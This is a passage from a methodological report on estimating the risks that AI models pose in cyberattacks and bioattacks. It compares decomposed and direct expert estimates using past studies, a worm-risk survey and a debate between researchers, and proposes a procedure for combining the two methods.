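| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
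| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they subtracted one error from the other to get that figure. Dividing the errors instead gives a typical improvement of about fourfold.

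The evidence that splitting a question makes estimates less accurate is even weaker, because splitting did significantly worse on only one question, which was about Argentine immigrants. One part of that question was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two and which the organisers of a safeguard review would look up.

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting is worthwhile if the total is both extreme and uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. They also suggest comparing how much people's direct estimates of the total differ with how much the totals calculated from their parts differ. If the direct estimates are closer together, organisers should use those.

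In the experiment's data, this comparison identifies the more accurate method for nine of the ten quantities. The exception is car accidents, where splitting helped most. The middle half of the direct answers ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, a narrower spread than for the split answers, but the true number was 24.1 million. Agreement among experts is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, but experts can also agree on a number far too low.

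### Overconfidence and over-reporting

Splitting a question improves experts' ranges less than it improves their best guesses. People who answered MacGregor and Armstrong's questions directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. With the split versions, the figures were 33% and 9%. People were slightly less overconfident with the split versions, but only because they expected fewer of their answers to be that close.

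Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students how long they would take to complete software projects. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates. The ranges were just as narrow when the students estimated each subtask separately, and training in estimation didn't help. A procedure that encouraged the students to set generous upper and lower limits did help.

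This experiment is especially relevant to circumvention time, which also depends on how long a difficult technical task takes. Organisers shouldn't expect realistic ranges just from dividing the work into stages. They should push experts to explain what could make the job much faster or slower than they think.

Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) got a more favourable result in their experiment, where splitting improved calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. MacGregor and Armstrong add that splitting made the estimates more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. The effect on overconfidence seems to depend on the task and on how the organisers ask for the range.

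Those experiments mostly concern estimates whose parts are multiplied. Reviewers also add parts together, for example when they sum the attempts by different types of attacker, which can introduce its own bias. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000) asked 87 employees of a survey centre how many telephone calls they had made from work, then checked the answers against billing records for the employees they could match.

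| Calls over six months | How the question was split | Average reported | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Not split | 70 | 88 |
| Local | By month | 209 | 72 |
| Long-distance | Not split | 72 | 82 |
| Long-distance | By month | 68 | 37 |
| Long-distance | By city called | 184 | 85 |

People who answered a single question reported slightly too few calls, while those who answered several reported two to three times the actual number. Many of the comparisons were not statistically significant, since each group had only 13 to 15 people with records, but splitting a question raised the answers in every case. Belli and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's tendency to overestimate small categories and underestimate large ones.

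Estimating attempts separately for each month, or for each of a dozen kinds of criminal group, could inflate the total in the same way. However, Belli and colleagues cite earlier work in which splitting made reports more accurate by helping people recall and count particular events. Separate categories may therefore help an investigator who can list last year's serious attacks one by one, but they probably won't help one who is guessing at the number in each category.

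### From almanacs to rare attacks

A rare attack resembles the larger almanac quantities in that few people have any feel for the total. But MacGregor and Armstrong tested only very large numbers. They expected people to guess too high when the true number is tiny, such as the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year.

The parts are also less familiar. A student estimating sales of camera film has met many families and seen their cameras, but nobody has comparable experience of how many biologists would want to start an epidemic. Each part should be easier to estimate than the whole. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, the number of people with a biology PhD clearly is, but the share of them who would attempt an attack may not be. A formula for attacks can also leave out a route to an attack, whereas a formula for film sales covers every roll by definition.

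There is even less evidence about multiplying probabilities along a chain of attack steps. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared forecasts split into parts with those of a control group. The successes they list mostly involve forecasting a series of figures over time, for example by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, which has little in common with estimating the probability of a six-step attack.

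*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz et al., 1996) probably describes the closest experiment. Business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through conditional probabilities, and the conditional method was more reliable and more accurate. In the security example, an expert using this method might estimate that an attack succeeds 1% of the time if the victim's staff notice it early and 6% of the time if they don't. If staff notice 60% of attacks early, the overall chance of success is 60% × 1% + 40% × 6%, or 3%.

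This calculation is a weighted average, and Kleinmuntz and colleagues think it works because combining the answers reduces random errors. Multiplying estimates in a chain of steps increases the error instead. If every estimate has an independent random error of about 30%, an average of two equally important estimates has an error of about 21%, but a product of three has an error of about 52%. That chain is better than a direct estimate only if the direct estimate's error is larger than about 52%. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) derives a general formula for this comparison, based on the errors in the parts.

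The forum review proposes an experiment in which four forecasters split 70 yes-or-no questions and spend 20 minutes on each, randomly using either a breakdown or a direct estimate. They could finish in under six hours. The experiment would be worth doing for events with a moderate chance of happening, but it would be a poor test for rare attacks, because if 70 events each had a 1% chance, probably at most one would happen.

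### Two methods for the risk of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti used both methods in their study of AI-enabled computer worms, cited earlier for its damage estimates. They invited 33 people to take a survey. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded in the summer of 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In a second wave the following winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded.

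Respondents compared a world without further AI progress to one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop the powerful tools such worms depend on. They were to assume that the AI model had no safeguards and anyone could download it.

The breakdown covered five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, respondents estimated the chance that its members would be able to launch a major worm within a year and the chance that at least one would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack by that class. The expected damage is then

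**[1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × average damage**

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. For example, if the chances for the five classes were 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, this chance would be 15%. Halstead and Righetti counted only the first major attack because it might inspire other attackers or lead companies to improve their defences, and they saw no good way to model either effect. They kept the number of factors small because extra ones are likely to be correlated and give the modeller more choices that are hard to check.

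On this calculation, the AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to expected annual damage. The 90% range for each group of estimators spans one to two orders of magnitude.

Survey respondents also made two direct estimates. The first was the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. With the AI capability, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold, to 15%. For the second, respondents gave the probability that total damage from all worms in 2026 would fall in each of several bands. The researchers calculated an expected value from these probabilities, and respondents could adjust it.

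To compare the answers, Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline chance of a $10 billion attack into dollars by assuming that such an attack would cause $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The table applies the same conversion to the AI scenario, on the assumption that only the chance of an attack changes.

| Respondents and question | Baseline, per year | With the AI capability | Increase | Added damage |
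|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, chance of a $10 billion attack | $2.4 billion | $8.4 billion | 3.5-fold | $6 billion |
| Experts, total damage | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5-fold | $52 billion |
| Superforecasters, chance of a $10 billion attack | $1 billion | $3 billion | 3-fold | $2 billion |
| Superforecasters, total damage | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3-fold | $23 billion |

The two questions produce similar estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk, but their baselines differ by a factor of about six for the experts and ten for the superforecasters. A decision-maker with a limit of $10 billion a year on added damage would accept the capability based on the estimates from one question and reject it based on those from the other.

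Most of the gap probably comes from the top of the scale. The question about total damage included a band from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and the median forecast in both groups gave it about a 0.1% chance. At the bottom of the band, that chance adds $1 billion a year, as much as the superforecasters' entire baseline on the other question. At the middle, it adds $5.5 billion, more than half of their $10 billion total. The conversion from the chance of a $10 billion attack, by contrast, assumes damage of around $100 billion at most. The total also includes smaller and repeated attacks. Partition dependence may also have contributed, since respondents saw an outcome listed that few of them might have thought of themselves.

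Halstead and Righetti consider the higher baselines implausible, partly because they are about ten times the historical average. That comparison is inconclusive, because if the chance of a trillion-dollar worm were 0.1% a year, 16 years would pass without one 98% of the time. A better reason for doubt is that the worst of the insurer Lloyd's scenarios put the damage at less than $200 billion. The respondents had no chance to discuss how a worm could do more than five times as much damage, so it isn't clear whether they had a reason for their estimates or were just filling in the bands.

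The breakdown and the question about a $10 billion attack agree much better, but they are not independent. The researchers supplied the damage figures for both, using a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for the breakdown. If the damage ranges for both are 90% ranges of lognormal distributions, each has a mean of about $40 billion. The two methods therefore agree mainly on the chance of an attack, and an error in the damage estimates would affect both results equally.

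The three groups of estimators (the researchers, the experts and the superforecasters) broadly agreed on the size of the risk in the breakdown, but they disagreed about which attackers it would come from, especially in the AI scenario. They differed most on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level groups are. Two experts could agree on the total risk and still disagree about whether safeguards are worth having, because respondents expected safeguards to work mainly against less skilled attackers. For example, suppose safeguards would prevent 90% of the attacks by less skilled attackers and none by anyone else. The safeguards would remove 72% of the risk if those attackers caused 80% of it, but only 18% if those attackers caused 20%.

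The survey also shows that a direct estimate can leave disagreement unexplained. Halstead and Righetti asked how much the risk would fall if companies kept the models on their own servers and trained them to refuse dangerous requests. The median respondent in each group expected a reduction, but people disagreed strongly about its size. Their written comments mention several possible reasons, including the theft of models by sophisticated attackers and the difficulty of telling attackers from legitimate researchers. Nobody gave numbers for these, so there is no way to tell which of them explains the disagreement.

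### The dispute over direct questions

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger and Jakub Krys of SaferAI debated the two methods in a public discussion of SaferAI's cyber models. Roger guessed that experts would be more accurate if, instead of multiplying estimates for separate attack steps, SaferAI described an AI model's abilities to them and asked for the annual risk.

Roger mainly argues that a good estimate has to include every consideration that could greatly change the result. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. Defenders would spend more on security as their losses rose, and attackers would run out of easy targets. Governments might step in, and AI could help companies find and fix their own flaws. Experts can take all of this into account when they answer a broad question, but a fixed formula includes only what its designer put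 in. Roger still wants experts to explain their reasons, with explicit models if they like, so that others can check them.

Krys replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants in *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) also said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. But finding the parts easier doesn't necessarily make the total more accurate. Krys's stronger argument is that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so they may have entirely different scenarios in mind when they answer a broad one. A breakdown keeps them on the same scenario. It also shows which steps the risk comes from, which a company needs to know when it decides what to protect.

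Krys also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a poor reason to prefer such questions, because experts who agree about every part but disagree about the total must disagree about the formula. Using only their agreed answers hides that disagreement, since the organisers chose the formula.

In a hypothetical case, two experts agree that criminals will make 50 attempts a year, that 3% will succeed and that each success will cost $50 million, so the expected cost is $75 million a year. One expert also thinks that news of the first success would attract another 100 attempts, while the other thinks it would lead companies to close the gap in their safeguards within weeks. If asked directly for the annual cost, they might answer $225 million and $50 million. The breakdown misses this disagreement because it has no question about how the first success would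 affect the rest of the year.

Krys conceded that the textbook evidence he cited for narrow questions, including the experiment by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, is old and may not apply to this kind of model. He agreed that the models' fixed picture of attackers and defenders is probably their biggest drawback, and that combining the narrow answers might lose whatever accuracy they gained. He also had no good answer to the possibility that experts with different scenarios in mind produce a better average, as crowds sometimes do. But he doubted that experts asked a broad question would handle the effects the models leave out any better.

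Roger is right that agreement on the parts doesn't support the total, and the worm study supports Krys's view that it is useful to know where the risk comes from. Neither Roger nor Krys had data on which method is more accurate for cyberattacks. SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to calibrate its breakdowns, but Krys said SaferAI had lacked the time and money to pay experts for both. The one scenario it estimated with human experts cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Adding a direct question for an existing panel should cost far less, so most reviews have little reason to use only one method.

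### The "all things considered" estimate

Righetti had already combined the two in the 2025 study of lone attackers. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it. They first gave a range for each parameter, for each type of attacker, in an interactive version of the model. The program then showed them the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths that their answers implied. They then gave an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ from the calculated one. Righetti shared a summary of everyone's results and reasons, pointed out clear errors to the people who had made them, and let everyone revise their answers.

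Several reviewers chose figures different from their calculated results, but overall the model approximated their beliefs well. This agreement is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasoning and had just seen the calculated result. MacGregor and Armstrong cite research in which people who had estimated a quantity in two ways usually settled on a figure between the two, so a final estimate given right after the calculated one is likely to be pulled towards it.

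Halstead and Righetti avoided part of this problem in the worm survey by leaving their own estimates out of the background material. They later decided it would have been better to share them, because respondents would have had more information and the reasons for any disagreement would have been clearer. Organisers can get the benefits of both approaches by collecting a direct estimate before they show anyone the model and sharing the full reasoning afterwards.

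In the lone-attacker study's main AI scenario, the specialists' final median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These figures imply that the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people without the AI but only 1.2 million with it. The specialists may have believed that the less skilled attackers whom AI helps would cause smaller epidemics, or the mismatch may only be an effect of comparing medians. Comparing each specialist's two answers, and asking about any that don't fit together, would show which explanation is right.

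### A procedure for using both

A safeguard review could build on Righetti's method as follows:

1. Give every expert the scenario sheet, and ask privately for the overall risk, with a range and a few sentences of reasons. Do this before showing them the formula.
2. Take the experts through the breakdown, and calculate a separate total from each person's answers.
3. Show each expert their two totals and ask what explains the difference.
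4. Let experts correct their answers, and change the formula if they have found something missing from it.
5. Ask for an "all things considered" estimate, then report it along with the original direct and calculated figures.

The direct question needs to be worded as carefully as the narrow ones. If an expert who has a rare disaster in mind is asked only how much harm to expect in a year, they could reasonably give either the long-run average or the harm in a typical year, which is zero. Asking for the chance that harm in a year will exceed each of several amounts, and calculating the average from those chances, is safer. The amounts should be the same ones that the breakdown uses, so that a gap between the two estimates, like the one in the worm study, doesn't come from using different scales.

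In the invented example of attacks on company networks, the breakdown put the safeguarded model's added harm at $35 million a year, below the $50 million limit. Suppose the experts' direct estimates centre on $90 million. The organisers ask why and learn that the experts included $15 million of harm from attacks on hospitals and local councils, although the scenario sheet covers only companies. The experts also expected publicity about the model to attract 20 more attempts a year than the 50 in the formula. At a 3% success rate and $50 million per success, those attempts add $30 million, leaving $10 million that nobody can explain.

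| | Calculated from the parts | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original added harm | $35 million | $90 million |
| Hospitals and councils, moved to another pathway | – | −$15 million |
| Attempts that publicity would attract | +$30 million | – |
| **Revised added harm** | **$65 million** | **$75 million** |

Both methods now put the model over the limit. The $15 million still counts towards the total if the limit covers all pathways.

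The direct estimate can also be wrong. An expert might answer $400 million, see that their estimates of the parts imply $75 million, and realise that they had treated the worst attack they had ever investigated as typical. They should then lower the direct estimate and keep the formula unchanged.

Organisers have to be careful with the fourth step, because they could make almost any formula match the direct estimate by adjusting it enough. The agreement would then be worthless. They should accept a change only if the expert can justify it without mentioning the total. The extra 20 attempts would qualify if, for example, attempts had risen after earlier releases. If the expert says only that the result seems too low, that is a good reason to keep looking but not enough to justify a change.

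Tracing a gap takes time, so organisers should concentrate on gaps that could change the decision. Some of these will remain after everyone has explained their reasoning, and organisers should not average the figures when that happens. The average of $35 million and $90 million is $62.5 million, which neither method supports, and it hides that the two methods give different answers about whether the model passes. Organisers can compare how widely the experts' answers vary under each method, as MacGregor and Armstrong suggest, but the car-accident question shows why they shouldn't rely on that alone. They should give the decision-maker both figures, along with the experts' best account of what the formula might be missing.
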